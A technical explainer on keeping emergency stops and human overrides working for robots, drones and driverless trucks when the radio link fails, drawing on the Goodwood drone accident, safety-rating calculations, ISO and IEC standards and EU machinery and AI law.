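# Stopping and Overriding Autonomous Robots When the Communication Link Fails

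## What a human override is and how a lost link defeats it

A human override is any command from a person that takes precedence over what a machine is doing. People who supervise mobile robots, drones and driverless vehicles usually send it by radio, from a handset, a laptop or a control room, because a cable would restrict the machine's movement. When the radio connection fails, the person loses the usual means of stopping the machine, and what it does next depends on its design.

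An incident at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026 may have shown this in public. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV (2026), a humanoid robot fell onto its back during a demonstration after its remote connection had reportedly failed. It thrashed its arms and legs while several engineers tried to hold it down and struggled to switch it off. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) gives much the same account. *Robot umanoidi fuori controllo in Cina, i video dei malfunzionamenti*, from the Italian agency Adnkronos, reports that the remote control itself stopped working. *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026), from the Russian agency RIA Novosti, credits the footage to a visitor and does not mention a lost connection.

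All of this rests on video and the posts that spread with it. None of these outlets named the robot's maker, and nobody has published a technical finding. An entry in the OECD's international incident database, *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026), attributes several humanoid malfunctions around the event to "technical failures" in an AI-generated summary. A lost link is therefore only a plausible explanation, since a robot whose own controller had failed might thrash in the same way while its remote still worked.

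### Stop, takeover and redirection

A human override can be a stop, a takeover or a redirection. A stop needs the least from the link, because one short message is enough and the machine carries it out alone. A designer can also add a timer, called a watchdog, that stops the machine when messages no longer arrive. A stop that a person triggers by hand to avert or reduce a hazard is an emergency stop. A protective stop is not a human override, because a safety device such as a light curtain triggers it.

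In a takeover, the person steers the machine directly. The person must be able to send a steady stream of commands and, unless the machine is in sight, receive pictures or sensor readings from it, all with little delay. A redirection gives the machine a new goal or limit, such as an order for a drone to fly home or for a driverless car to pull over. One message may be enough, but the machine's own navigation has to carry it out, so a redirection is little help when the navigation is the problem.

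A robot can treat the loss of its signal as a command to stop, but it cannot get a steering instruction such as "a little to the left" that way. A design that copes well with link loss can therefore preserve the stop and perhaps one redirection that the designer chose in advance. It cannot preserve the takeover, because the operator needs a working link to steer the robot.

### From the decision to the motors

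A stop command passes from the person through a sender, a radio link, a receiver and a controller before it reaches the motors, and the stop fails if any one of these fails. A drone accident in England shows most of the ways this can happen and is far better documented than the Beijing incident. *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021) is the report on the accident by the United Kingdom's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB).

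On 4 July 2019 a 95 kg drone, three metres long, flew a demonstration at Goodwood Aerodrome before about 200 guests. About 65 seconds after take-off it levelled off without a command from the remote pilot. He told the colleague next to him, who operated the kill switch. This was a separate radio system for shutting down the motors, but it had no effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, until its battery ran down and it fell into a field 40 m from occupied houses. No one was injured.

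A human override takes time because someone has to notice the problem, decide and act, and designers tend to overlook this delay. The operator had calculated that at 11 m/s and a height of 20 m the drone would hit the ground 2.02 seconds after its motors stopped, 22 m further on. This calculation allowed no time for anyone to react, although the procedure was for one man to tell another, who then typed a command into a laptop. The buffer zone on the spectators' side of the display area was 45 m wide, and AAIB investigators worked out that at 11 m/s the kill switch had to operate within 2.1 seconds to keep the falling drone inside it. At 16.7 m/s, the top display speed in the operator's own papers, the limit was 0.7 seconds. Video showed the drone reaching 25 m/s, at which it would have travelled 50 m even after an instant cut-off.

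The sender was a bare circuit board hanging from that laptop by a USB cable. The operator had promised a kill switch for every spotter, but only one was available that day. Handheld senders have other problems, since their batteries run out and people put them down. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) describes a video in which a robot under test kicked the remote out of the engineer's hand.

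The radio link of the kill switch worked in one direction only. The drone sent nothing back to confirm that it could hear the transmitter, so if the connection died, nobody would learn of it until they needed it. (The pilot's own control link did have an alarm for lost contact.)

On the receiving side, the investigators found a prototyping board with loose jumper wires, and the failure of any one wire could disable the kill switch. A relay and a battery lead had come off the board. After they reattached both, the switch worked every time they tried it, but it is unclear whether the parts came off in the air or on impact.

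The design of the controller itself made the drone harder to stop. The relay sat in the flight controller's power supply and was "normally closed", meaning that current flowed through it unless the kill switch acted. Stopping the drone required a live battery, an intact receiver and a message that got through, so losing any one of these left the drone flying. When the flight controller lost the pilot's signal, it levelled the drone and held the last throttle setting. The pilot had just begun a climbing turn, so the drone kept climbing.

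The last stage is the motors and brakes. On the Airspeeder, the relay stopped the flight controller from sending commands, which stopped the motors without disconnecting them. In a factory machine, this stage usually consists of contactors, which are heavy electrical switches, and mechanical brakes. Contacts can weld shut and brake linings can wear out, and the stop command then fails even if it arrives intact from the button.

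The AAIB could not establish why the pilot lost control, according to an abstract of its findings, *Final Report UAV vicinity Goodwood West Sussex UK 4 july 2019* (2021). This is common because a lost signal leaves little evidence. This drone also carried no flight recorder.

### Why links fail

Link loss is the state in which the machine no longer receives valid commands in time, whatever the cause. The usual causes are these:

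- Range. In open space the received power falls with the square of the distance, so a transmitter with a hundredth of the power reaches a tenth as far. The Airspeeder had flown in Australia with a 1 W transmitter and flew at Goodwood with 10 mW. AAIB investigators still expected that to be enough for a flight so close to the pilot.
- Obstruction. Walls, terrain, metal and human bodies absorb or reflect radio waves, and seawater blocks nearly all of them within metres. The Airspeeder's crew checked reception by carrying the control box around the edge of the flight area, but they carried it outside the aluminium frame in which it would fly. They did not check the kill switch's reception in this way at all.
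- Interference from other transmitters. At Goodwood the investigators thought the aerodrome's navigation beacon an unlikely culprit. The British radio regulator confirmed that mobile phone networks and other short-range devices could have been using the same frequency that day.
- Jamming, which is interference on purpose.
- A network outage, for machines that receive their commands through Wi-Fi, a mobile network or a remote server. The radio on the machine may be in perfect order while a router three rooms away, or a data centre in another country, is down.
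- A flat battery, in the handset or in the receiver.
- Crashed software at either end. This one is treacherous, because a frozen program can leave the radio connected and the signal display at full strength while no command gets through.

In all of these cases, the machine detects only that valid commands have stopped arriving, so the definition is based on that effect. The cause still matters when asking whether a second channel would have survived. A jammer can take out two radios at once, while a flat handset battery disables only that handset. The Airspeeder's kill switch had its own battery and operated at 433 MHz, separate from the controls at 915 MHz, but it failed at the same time as the controls.

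### Stop categories and the safe state

"Stop" can mean any of three things under IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) use as their reference an emergency stop from Siemens in which two contactors disconnect the machine's actuators. A category 1 stop brakes the machine under control, then cuts the power. For example, an industrial arm with a heavy part in its gripper slows down along its path and comes to rest before the contactors open and the brakes hold it. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control but leaves the power on. The standard example is an arm whose motors hold it in position while a worker loads the next part.

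The category numbers do not rank the stops from best to worst. A motor without power cannot brake, so a heavy machine may well travel further after a category 0 stop than after a category 1 stop, unless its mechanical brakes are good.

Which one is right depends on the safe state, the condition the stop is meant to reach, in which the machine poses an acceptable risk. An arm bolted to the floor is in a safe state when it is at rest with the power off and the brakes on. Other machines have no such simple safe state. A walking robot falls over when it loses power, and a car stopped in the fast lane at night is in great danger. Had the Airspeeder's kill switch worked, 95 kg would have fallen from up to 20 m and hit the ground with about 18,700 joules, roughly the energy of a 1.2-tonne car at 20 km/h. Only the empty grass underneath could make that acceptable, so the safe state depended on the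 place as much as on the machine.

### How reliable a stop has to be

Engineers grade the reliability of a safety function on two scales. ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels (PL) from a to e, with e the strictest. IEC 62061 and its parent standard, IEC 61508, use safety integrity levels (SIL). Both scales are based mainly on the PFHD, the average probability per hour that the safety function fails dangerously. For a stop function, a dangerous failure means that the machine would keep moving when someone pressed the button.

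| PL | PFHD (per hour) | Corresponding SIL | Same SIL, per demand (IEC 61508) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | – |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |

IEC 61508 also has a SIL 4, which machinery standards do not use. A PL requires more than a low PFHD. The assessor also considers redundancy, the share of dangerous faults that the system detects by itself, and whether one event could disable both halves of a redundant pair.

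The hourly rates of dangerous failure for parts in a chain add up. In the Siemens reference that Ding and colleagues cite, the button and its wiring contribute 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the safety controller with its input and output modules contributes 5.00 × 10⁻⁹. The total is about 5.9 × 10⁻⁹, or one dangerous failure in about 170 million hours. This leaves ample room under the PL e limit of 10⁻⁷ for the contactors at the end of the chain.

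The last column of the table gives the probability that the stop will fail when someone needs it. IEC 61508 uses this measure for functions that people call on no more than once a year. The probability depends on how often dangerous faults develop and how often the stop is tested. Suppose a kill switch develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and only a test reveals them. On average, a fault goes undetected for half the interval between tests, so the probability of failure on demand is about 10⁻⁶ × T/2, where T is the interval in hours. Testing once a year gives 0.0044, or 1 in 230. Testing the same hardware every eight hours gives 1 in 250,000, about a thousand times lower, provided the test can reveal the fault. The Airspeeder's kill switch worked on the ground before take-off but failed in flight.

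Some failures have no natural hourly rate. If a camera misses one raised hand in a hundred, the failure probability per demand is 10⁻², and converting that to a probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFHD) requires knowing how often people raise their hands.

### Controllers that nobody wrote

The grading works well for buttons, relays and contactors, whose failures engineers have counted for decades. It works much less well for a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. In a conventional controller, an inspector can trace the code from the line that reads the stop signal to the line that sets the motors to zero. The code in a typical learned controller is a short routine of multiplications and additions that converts joint angles, tilt and other measurements into motor targets many times a second. How the robot moves its legs depends on a large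 table of numbers, often hundreds of thousands or more, and no single number represents "stop" or "left knee". An optimisation procedure adjusted these numbers over many simulated attempts until the robot walked.

If a learned controller receives the stop command as just another input, nothing in the code guarantees that the robot will come to a standstill. Training makes a stop likely in situations that resemble the training, but a robot on its back with two engineers on top of it may be in a very different situation. Whether the Beijing robot had a learned controller is unknown. An unsuitable output recurs whenever the same inputs do, and a second copy of the controller would produce it too, so this kind of failure doesn't have an hourly rate as failure from wear does.

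Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that the reliability of AI-based control is still being researched and that safety standards lag behind the technology. Ding and colleagues met a related limit when they built a stop function for a humanoid in a small factory cell. Established methods exist for calculating the performance level (PL) of their light curtain, button and safety controller. But the stop message then passed through the robot's onboard computer, which has no safety rating, to the maker's balancing software. They could not establish the probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFHD) for that part of the path, so they could not establish its PL.

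## What standards and law require of a stop

Assessing a stop function means checking how it behaves, how reliable it is and whether the machine may legally be sold. International standards supply most of the technical detail. In the European Union, machinery law sets general goals. If a manufacturer follows a standard that the EU has listed for that law, the machine is presumed to comply.

### The emergency stop in ISO 13850

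ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires a device that a person can operate with a single action, typically a red mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background. The stop command must take priority over all other functions in every operating mode. The stop must be category 0 or category 1, both of which end with the power off, and this is awkward for a robot that needs power to stay standing. The stop function must reach at least performance level (PL) c, or higher if the risk assessment requires it.

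The button also has to latch, which means it stays down after the person lets go. The stop command lasts until somebody releases the button by hand, usually with a twist. Releasing it must not restart the machine, but only permit a restart by a separate command. Without these rules, someone who let go of the button to help a trapped colleague could set the machine moving again. Ding and colleagues applied the same principle to every stop in their humanoid cell. The operator had to clear the light curtain or release the button, and then confirm on a screen before the robot could move.

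An emergency stop supplements other protection and cannot replace it, because it works only if somebody sees the danger and reaches the button in time. A light curtain triggers the stop automatically, so an engineer can calculate where to put it. ISO 13855 gives the formula S = K × T + C, where S is the minimum distance between the curtain and the danger, K is the assumed speed of the approaching person (1,600 mm/s for someone walking), T is the time from detection to standstill, and C allows for how far a hand can reach through before the curtain detects it. For a curtain that detects objects 30 mm wide, C is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm. If the machine takes half a second to stop, the curtain must be at least 1,600 × 0.5 + 128 = 928 mm away. Engineers can't do an equivalent calculation for a button because they don't know in advance how long a person will take to notice a problem.

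An emergency stop button on a handset still looks like one when the handset is out of range, so someone may press it without stopping the robot. ISO 13850 therefore requires measures to prevent confusion between active and inactive buttons, such as a button that lights up only while it is connected, or a rule that staff lock unused handsets away. Wireless control stations have their own standard, IEC 62745.

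### How the parts combine into a rating

Under ISO 13849-1, the assessor first judges whether an injury would be slight or serious, whether people enter the danger zone seldom or often, and whether they could get out of the way. If the injury would be serious, exposure is frequent and there is little chance of escape, the required performance level (PL) is e. If there is a fair chance of escape, the requirement drops to PL d. The assessor then checks whether the design reaches the required level, beginning with its architecture.

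The standard sorts architectures into categories, which are different from stop categories. In categories B and 1, a single chain of parts, called a channel, carries the stop, and one dangerous fault can disable it. Category 2 adds an automatic test at intervals. Categories 3 and 4 have two channels, each able to stop the machine alone. Category 4 also requires the system to detect faults before they can accumulate and disable both channels.

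The failure rate is expressed as the mean time to dangerous failure, or MTTFD. Makers of electronic parts can state it directly. For parts that wear out, the engineer derives it from B10D, the number of operations after which 10% of a sample have failed dangerously. The formula is MTTFD = B10D / (0.1 × operations per year). A contactor with a B10D of one million that switches ten times a day has an MTTFD of about 2,700 years. If the machine also uses it to cut power after every work cycle, once a minute for 16 hours a day, its MTTFD falls to about 29 years. An assessor therefore needs to know both the part and how the plant will use it.

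Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself, and its highest band begins at 99%. Typically, the safety controller reads an auxiliary contact on each contactor. If the main contacts have welded shut, the auxiliary contact is in the wrong position and the controller blocks the next start.

A common-cause failure occurs when one event, such as overheating, a voltage surge or a flooded cabinet, disables both channels. The assessor awards points for countermeasures such as separate cable routes and surge protection, and the design needs at least 65 out of 100.

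In a simplified calculation, a channel with an MTTFD of 100 years fails dangerously at a rate of 1/876,000, or 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is PL c. ISO 13849-1 caps the MTTFD of a single-channel design at 100 years, so category 1 can reach PL c at most. The Airspeeder's kill switch, with one channel and no self-test, could not have exceeded PL c even with far better wiring. With a second, identical channel and 99% of faults detected, the rate of both channels failing is only about 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour over a 20-year life, if they fail independently. But if 2% of dangerous failures hit both channels at once, those failures add 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If 10% do, they add 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, and the design no longer qualifies for PL e. Once a stop has two well-monitored channels, most of the remaining risk therefore comes from whatever the channels share.

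IEC 62061 uses the same ingredients but different formulas.

### The Siemens reference calculation

The Siemens calculation that Ding and colleagues cite covers the whole stop, from detection (the button) through evaluation (the safety controller) to reaction (the two contactors). All three subsystems reach PL e and SIL 3.

| Subsystem | PFHD under ISO 13849-1 | PFHD under IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
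| Detection | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

The total of 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ is about 7% of what PL e allows. One machine would fail dangerously about once in 15,000 years, and a fleet of 10,000 such machines running day and night would have about two dangerous failures every three years. The controller and its modules contribute two thirds of the total: 2.00 × 10⁻⁹ from the processor, 1.00 × 10⁻⁹ from the input module and 2.00 × 10⁻⁹ from the output module.

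The two standards give figures that differ by a factor of five for the same pair of contactors, probably because they assume different shares of common-cause failures. Ding and colleagues report a cautious 10% for the IEC 62061 calculation, whereas the method in ISO 13849-1 assumes 2% once a design has the required 65 points. The figure for the button also seems to depend heavily on the method. ISO 13849-1 caps the mean time to dangerous failure of a category 4 channel at 2,500 years, and 2% of the corresponding failure rate is about 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, almost exactly the figure in the table. An assessor can rely on the order of magnitude of such results, but should not read much into the difference between 7 × 10⁻⁹ and 12 × 10⁻⁹.

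The reference calculation follows the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1. The 2023 edition keeps the PL scale and the basic method.

### Arms and driverless trucks

The general standards leave the required PL to the risk assessment. Standards for particular kinds of machine settle part of it in advance.

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, with one part for the robot and another for its installation. It requires an emergency stop and a separate protective stop, to which the installer can connect gates and light curtains. The 2011 edition made performance level (PL) d with a category 3 architecture the default for nearly all safety functions. The 2025 edition has more specific requirements for individual functions, incorporates the earlier technical specification on robots that share a workspace with people, and adds cybersecurity.

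One rule in the 2011 edition covers the loss of connection to a wireless teach pendant, the handheld control unit a technician uses to program an arm from close by. The pendant has a three-position switch, and the arm can move only while the switch is in the middle position, so it stops if the technician lets go or clenches in fright. If a wireless pendant loses its connection in manual mode, the robot must make a protective stop, and it must not start moving again merely because the connection returns.

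ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, such as warehouse pallet carriers. Their brakes must engage automatically when the power fails. The emergency stop and the system for detecting people in the truck's path must meet performance level d (PL d). The standard is based on the assumption that a machine is safe once it is at rest without power, so it does not suit a walking humanoid.

### Why a camera classifier has no comparable figure

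A camera classifier is a program trained to identify what an image shows, such as whether a person is in the robot's path. Like a learned controller, it can make errors even when every component works correctly, so its failure rate cannot be calculated from component data.

Ordinary software has no failure rate either. For safety software, the standards require a controlled development process, with a written specification, reviews, a test for each requirement and a record of every change. The figure of 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ for the Siemens controller covers its electronics, on the assumption that its software went through such a process. A classifier doesn't fit this process well, because nobody can specify "a person" in terms of pixel values. As with a learned controller, a reviewer cannot trace a wrong answer to a line of code, and a second copy of the classifier would give the same wrong answer.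 Diagnostic coverage is also hard to claim, because the system has no correct answer to compare with the classifier's output.

A manufacturer could in principle measure the failure rate instead of calculating it. If a system runs for n hours without a dangerous failure, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the limit for PL e, would take 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 3,400 years for one camera. A thousand cameras could accumulate those hours in about three and a half years, but the result would apply only to the same software in the same kinds of scene, so a new version or a different warehouse would weaken the claim.

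In practice, designers keep such functions out of the rated part of the system. The humanoid in the Siemens cell also had its own obstacle stop, based on a laser scanner. Ding and colleagues kept it as an extra but left it out of their safety argument because they had not established its PL, diagnostic coverage or independence. They similarly hold that learned monitors that predict whether a robot can still stop without falling may reduce the risk but do not by themselves justify a PFHD. Some depth cameras do have a rated PL, but they measure distances and trigger when anything enters a set volume, without having to recognise a person.

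Standards bodies are trying to define a development process for AI that an assessor could accept. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is a technical report, so it offers guidance but contains no requirements. It distinguishes AI that carries out a safety function from AI that runs alongside one, and discusses how far existing methods can verify the technology. During 2025 the committee was working on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is to contain requirements. There were no harmonised standards on AI under EU machinery law as of August 2026, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational safety in Europe. A manufacturer who puts a classifier in the stop path therefore has no recognised standard to cite and has to argue the case individually.

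### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, and the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force until then. The Regulation covers arms, warehouse trucks and most other working robots. It excludes motor vehicles that fall under the EU's vehicle-approval law, means of transport by air and water, and aeronautical products as far as aviation law already covers the hazard. It also exempts machines that a laboratory builds for its own temporary research. An exhibitor may show a machine that does not comply at a trade fair if a visible sign states this. The organisers of a demonstration must still protect the people present, and this duty would apply to a European event like the one in Beijing.

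Section 1.2.4.3 of Annex III to the EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) turns the main rules of ISO 13850 into law, including that the emergency stop must latch, that restarting must take a separate action, and that the stop must only back up other safety measures. The device must be easy to see and quick to reach, and it must stop the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks. A machine does not need an emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time.

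Section 1.2.6 is the most important provision for link loss. It requires that no hazardous situation arise when the communication network is interrupted, returns or fluctuates. The machine must not start unexpectedly when the connection comes back. If someone has already commanded a stop, losing the link must not prevent the machine from completing it. A gripper must not drop its load. Section 1.2.1 adds that for wireless control, neither a failed nor a faulty connection may create a hazard.

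These provisions do not require a machine to halt whenever the link fails, but section 3.3.3 does for remote-controlled machinery, which a driver steers from a distance. Such a machine must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if the machine receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The Regulation lets the designer choose that time.

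An autonomous truck has no driver, only a supervisor who checks on it from time to time. Its control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when it receives orders remotely. The truck must either work in an enclosed zone with perimeter protection or carry devices that detect people and obstacles, and it may need both. The supervisory function in section 3.2.4 lets the supervisor only stop the truck, start it or send it to a safe position, so the supervisor may not take over the driving.

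Two sentences in section 3.2.4 will cause trouble for designers. One requires that the machinery be unable to operate when the supervisory function is not active. Whether a truck must stop when it loses its connection for ten seconds depends on what "active" means. The Regulation defines supervision as "non permanent", which suggests that short gaps are acceptable, but it sets no limit. The other sentence permits the supervisor's commands only while the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or through cameras. Taken literally, this would block a remote stop as soon as the video failed, which would conflict with section 1.2.1, under which nothing may impede stopping. The sensible reading applies the visibility condition to starting and moving the machine and allows a stop at any time.

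The emergency stop rule in Section 1.2.4 does not apply to the travelling function, so for a mobile robot with an arm, it covers the arm but not the wheels. For travel, the Regulation requires the machine to slow down, stop and hold its position safely in all permitted conditions. If safety requires it, the machine must also have an independent emergency device in case the main brake fails. For warehouse trucks, the emergency stop in ISO 3691-4 covers travel.

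The Regulation requires manufacturers to involve an independent testing body in certifying any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, but it does not define that phrase. Most classifiers' learned parameters are fixed by the time they leave the factory, so a manufacturer could argue that they no longer evolve. Machines with such behaviour or with varying levels of autonomy must record data on their software's safety-related decisions, and the records must remain available for a year. These records would help investigators after an accident like the Airspeeder's, where there was no flight recorder.

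### The stop button in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. According to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy, the person in charge must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The safe state matters for robots because if the AI system keeps a robot upright, simply ending the program would make it fall. The provision does not address what happens if the command never arrives.

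For most robots, Article 14 no longer applies directly. In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved machinery to the list of products governed by their own sector's laws. By 2 August 2028, the European Commission must add requirements equivalent to the AI Act's, including those of Article 14, to the Machinery Regulation. Until standards on AI exist under that Regulation, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act. For aircraft and drones, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it makes new aviation rules on AI safety components. Article 14 still applies directly to AI in medical devices, such as surgical robots in the high-risk class.

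The same amendment postponed the high-risk obligations. For the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

Critics object to the interval this creates. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* gives the example of a forklift whose AI-based emergency brake fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. It argues that until 2028 no law will impose equivalent AI-specific duties on the brake's maker, and that voluntary standards cannot fill the gap. The objection is fair for training data and quality management, which the Machinery Regulation barely covers. It is weaker for the stop itself, because the rules on emergency stops, lost connections and recorded safety decisions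 all apply from January 2027 to machines with or without AI.

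## Building a radio stop that treats silence as a stop command

EU machinery law sets goals for how a machine handles a lost connection but leaves the engineering to the designer, who can choose between two kinds of stop signal. A one-off signal is sent only when someone presses the button, and the machine must receive and recognise it at that moment. The Airspeeder's kill switch used a one-off signal, so any break in the signal path could cause a missed stop, in which the machine does not carry out the stop command.

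The handset transmits continuously while the machine is allowed to move, and the machine stops when the transmission ends. A flat battery, a wall or a jammer that cuts off the signal therefore has the same effect as pressing the stop button. The drawback is false stops, in which lost messages halt the machine when nobody wanted it to stop.

The 2006 Machinery Directive, as quoted in Hoist Magazine, requires a machine under wireless control to stop automatically when it does not receive correct control signals, including when communication fails, so in effect it requires a continuous signal. The Machinery Regulation keeps this rule only for remote-controlled machinery, so designers of other machines may choose a different response where stopping would be dangerous.

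### From heartbeat to standstill

The continuous signal usually takes the form of a heartbeat, a short message that the handset repeats at fixed intervals to keep the machine's watchdog timer from running out. With ten messages a second and a limit of 300 ms, the stop works like this:

1. Every 100 ms the handset reads the state of its button and sends it as "run" or "stop".
2. The receiver checks each message and discards any that are damaged, out of date or meant for another machine.
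3. Each valid "run" message sets the watchdog back to 300 ms.
4. A valid "stop" message stops the machine at once.
5. If the watchdog reaches zero, it triggers the same stop.
6. The machine stays stopped when the messages return, until a person deliberately restarts it.

IEC 62745, *Safety of machinery* (2017), calls the stop in step 4 an active stop and the one in step 5 a passive stop. The handset could also stop the robot by going silent when someone presses the button, but every stop would then take the full 300 ms. Sending a "stop" message avoids that wait whenever the link is working.

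The program that reads the button must also send the heartbeat. If a separate timer in the radio module sends it, the button program can freeze while the handset keeps transmitting "run". On the machine, a relay should likewise need current to keep the motors connected, so that they lose power if the watchdog's supply fails. The Airspeeder's relay instead needed current to disconnect the motors.

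### Why the watchdog belongs on the motor controller

Some motor controllers keep carrying out the last command until another one arrives. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when a robot with such a controller drove out of radio range. The researchers had built two trash barrels on hoverboard motors and operated them for a total of 20 hours on public plazas in Manhattan and Brooklyn. Hidden operators steered the barrels with gamepads, which sent commands over Wi-Fi to the motor controller through a small computer on the robot.

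An operator had to hold down a button to drive, and releasing it was meant to stop the robot at once. But releasing the button sent the stop command only once. In early tests, a robot could leave Wi-Fi range just before that command arrived, and the motor controller would keep executing the last message it had received. The Airspeeder's flight controller, which held the last throttle setting, had a similar flaw.

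Commands could no longer reach the motor controller, so software elsewhere in the system could not stop the motors. Bu and colleagues therefore recommend a watchdog on the motor controller board. Theirs shut down the motors after one second without a signal, whatever the previous command had been. The operator's software therefore had to keep sending commands, including a speed of zero to keep the robot still. After a shutdown, a researcher had to clear the watchdog's lock before the robot could move again.

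The position matters because a watchdog detects only failures upstream of it. A watchdog on the onboard computer would detect a Wi-Fi outage, but it would crash if the computer did, and it would miss a loose cable between the computer and the motor controller. A watchdog on the motor controller would detect all three failures, because each one stops the messages.

A designer can easily defeat this arrangement by accident. Robot software often repeats the latest speed command at a fixed rate to keep the motors running smoothly, and these repeats reset the watchdog even if the operator's link has been down for minutes. To prevent this, the onboard computer must either forward only fresh messages from the handset or pass on a counter that only the handset can advance. On an autonomous robot, the speed commands originate on board, so the supervisor's heartbeat needs its own watchdog.

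A watchdog on the motor controller doesn't help if the controller itself fails, for example when a power transistor short-circuits. Stopping the motors then requires a separate device that can cut their power.

### Sending a stop over an untrusted network

A heartbeat may pass through several radios, access points and routers that have no safety rating. Certifying them all would be impractical, because a single firmware update could invalidate the certification. Under the black-channel principle, the designer instead treats everything between the two ends as a black box that may lose, delay, damage, repeat or misdirect any message. The devices at the two ends use extra data in each message to carry out the safety checks.

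| What the network may do | How the receiving end detects it |
|---|---|
| Lose, repeat or reorder messages | A sequence number that rises by one with each message |
| Deliver a message late or not at all | A time limit |
| Change some of the bits | A checksum, a number calculated from the message's contents |
| Deliver a message from the wrong handset | An address that identifies sender and receiver |

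Sequence numbers and a watchdog can miss a delay. If a congested network queues the messages and delivers them in the right order and at the usual pace, but two seconds late, the sequence numbers rise as they should and the watchdog never runs out, yet pressing the button takes two seconds to have any effect. Bu and colleagues suggest choosing the length of message queues carefully and discarding old commands in favour of new ones. A stricter method is for the machine to send out a changing number that the handset must return within the time limit, but this needs a two-way link.

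IEC 62745 limits how often a damaged message may pass the checks. The hourly rate of undetected errors is Λ = R × ν × b, where R is the probability of an undetected error per message, ν is the number of safety messages per hour and b is the number of receivers. For a safety function, Λ must be less than 1% of the specified PFHD. The calculation assumes that one bit in a thousand arrives wrong, unless the manufacturer can prove a lower error rate. The method comes from IEC 61784-3, the standard for safety communication on industrial networks.

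At ten messages a second to one receiver, ν is 36,000 messages an hour. For a stop at the upper limit of PL c, 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, Λ must be less than 3 × 10⁻⁸, so R must be less than about 8 × 10⁻¹³. A 100-bit message with a 16-bit checksum that catches every error of up to three bits does not meet this limit. The probability of four or more wrong bits is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, and roughly one in 65,536 of those errors produces a matching checksum. R is therefore 5.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and Λ is 2 × 10⁻⁶, more than 60 times the limit. A 32-bit checksum would reduce Λ to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

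The black-channel principle allows a message to pass through unrated equipment, but the device that acts on the message still needs a rating. The balancing software in Ding and colleagues' humanoid cell had no rating, so the principle would not have helped there.

### What IEC 62745 requires

The current edition, IEC (2017), covers radio and infrared controls that a person operates. It does not cover wireless links between other parts of a machine, such as a light curtain and its controller. Every system must have an automatic stop and at least one safety-related stop that a person triggers with a dedicated control.

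The automatic stop must activate when the receiver detects no valid signal within a set time. The machine's risk assessment determines this time, which should not exceed 0.5 seconds. In standards, "should" marks a recommendation, so a longer time is possible but needs a good reason. The one-second limit on the trash barrels was twice the recommended maximum.

Each safety-related stop must reach at least SIL 1 or PL c, and no single fault may disable it. A single-channel design can reach PL c, but a single fault can still disable it. The automatic stop must also be at least as reliable as the most reliable of the other safety-related stops.

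If an operator is pushing a joystick forward when the link fails and is still pushing when it recovers, the machine must not move. The receiver has to ignore all hazardous commands until it receives a neutral message, one in which no control calls for movement. Movement also requires a deliberate action by the operator, such as releasing the joystick and pushing it again. If someone pressed the stop button, only a reset at the same handset can clear the stop, and interrupting the power must not clear it.

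An emergency stop must be available at all times, which is hard to guarantee for a handset that can go out of range. IEC 62745 therefore also allows a "general safe stop", which switches off the same safety outputs but only needs to work while the handset is in control of the machine. Its button is preferably black, and a red one must not have a yellow background, so that people don't mistake it for an emergency stop.

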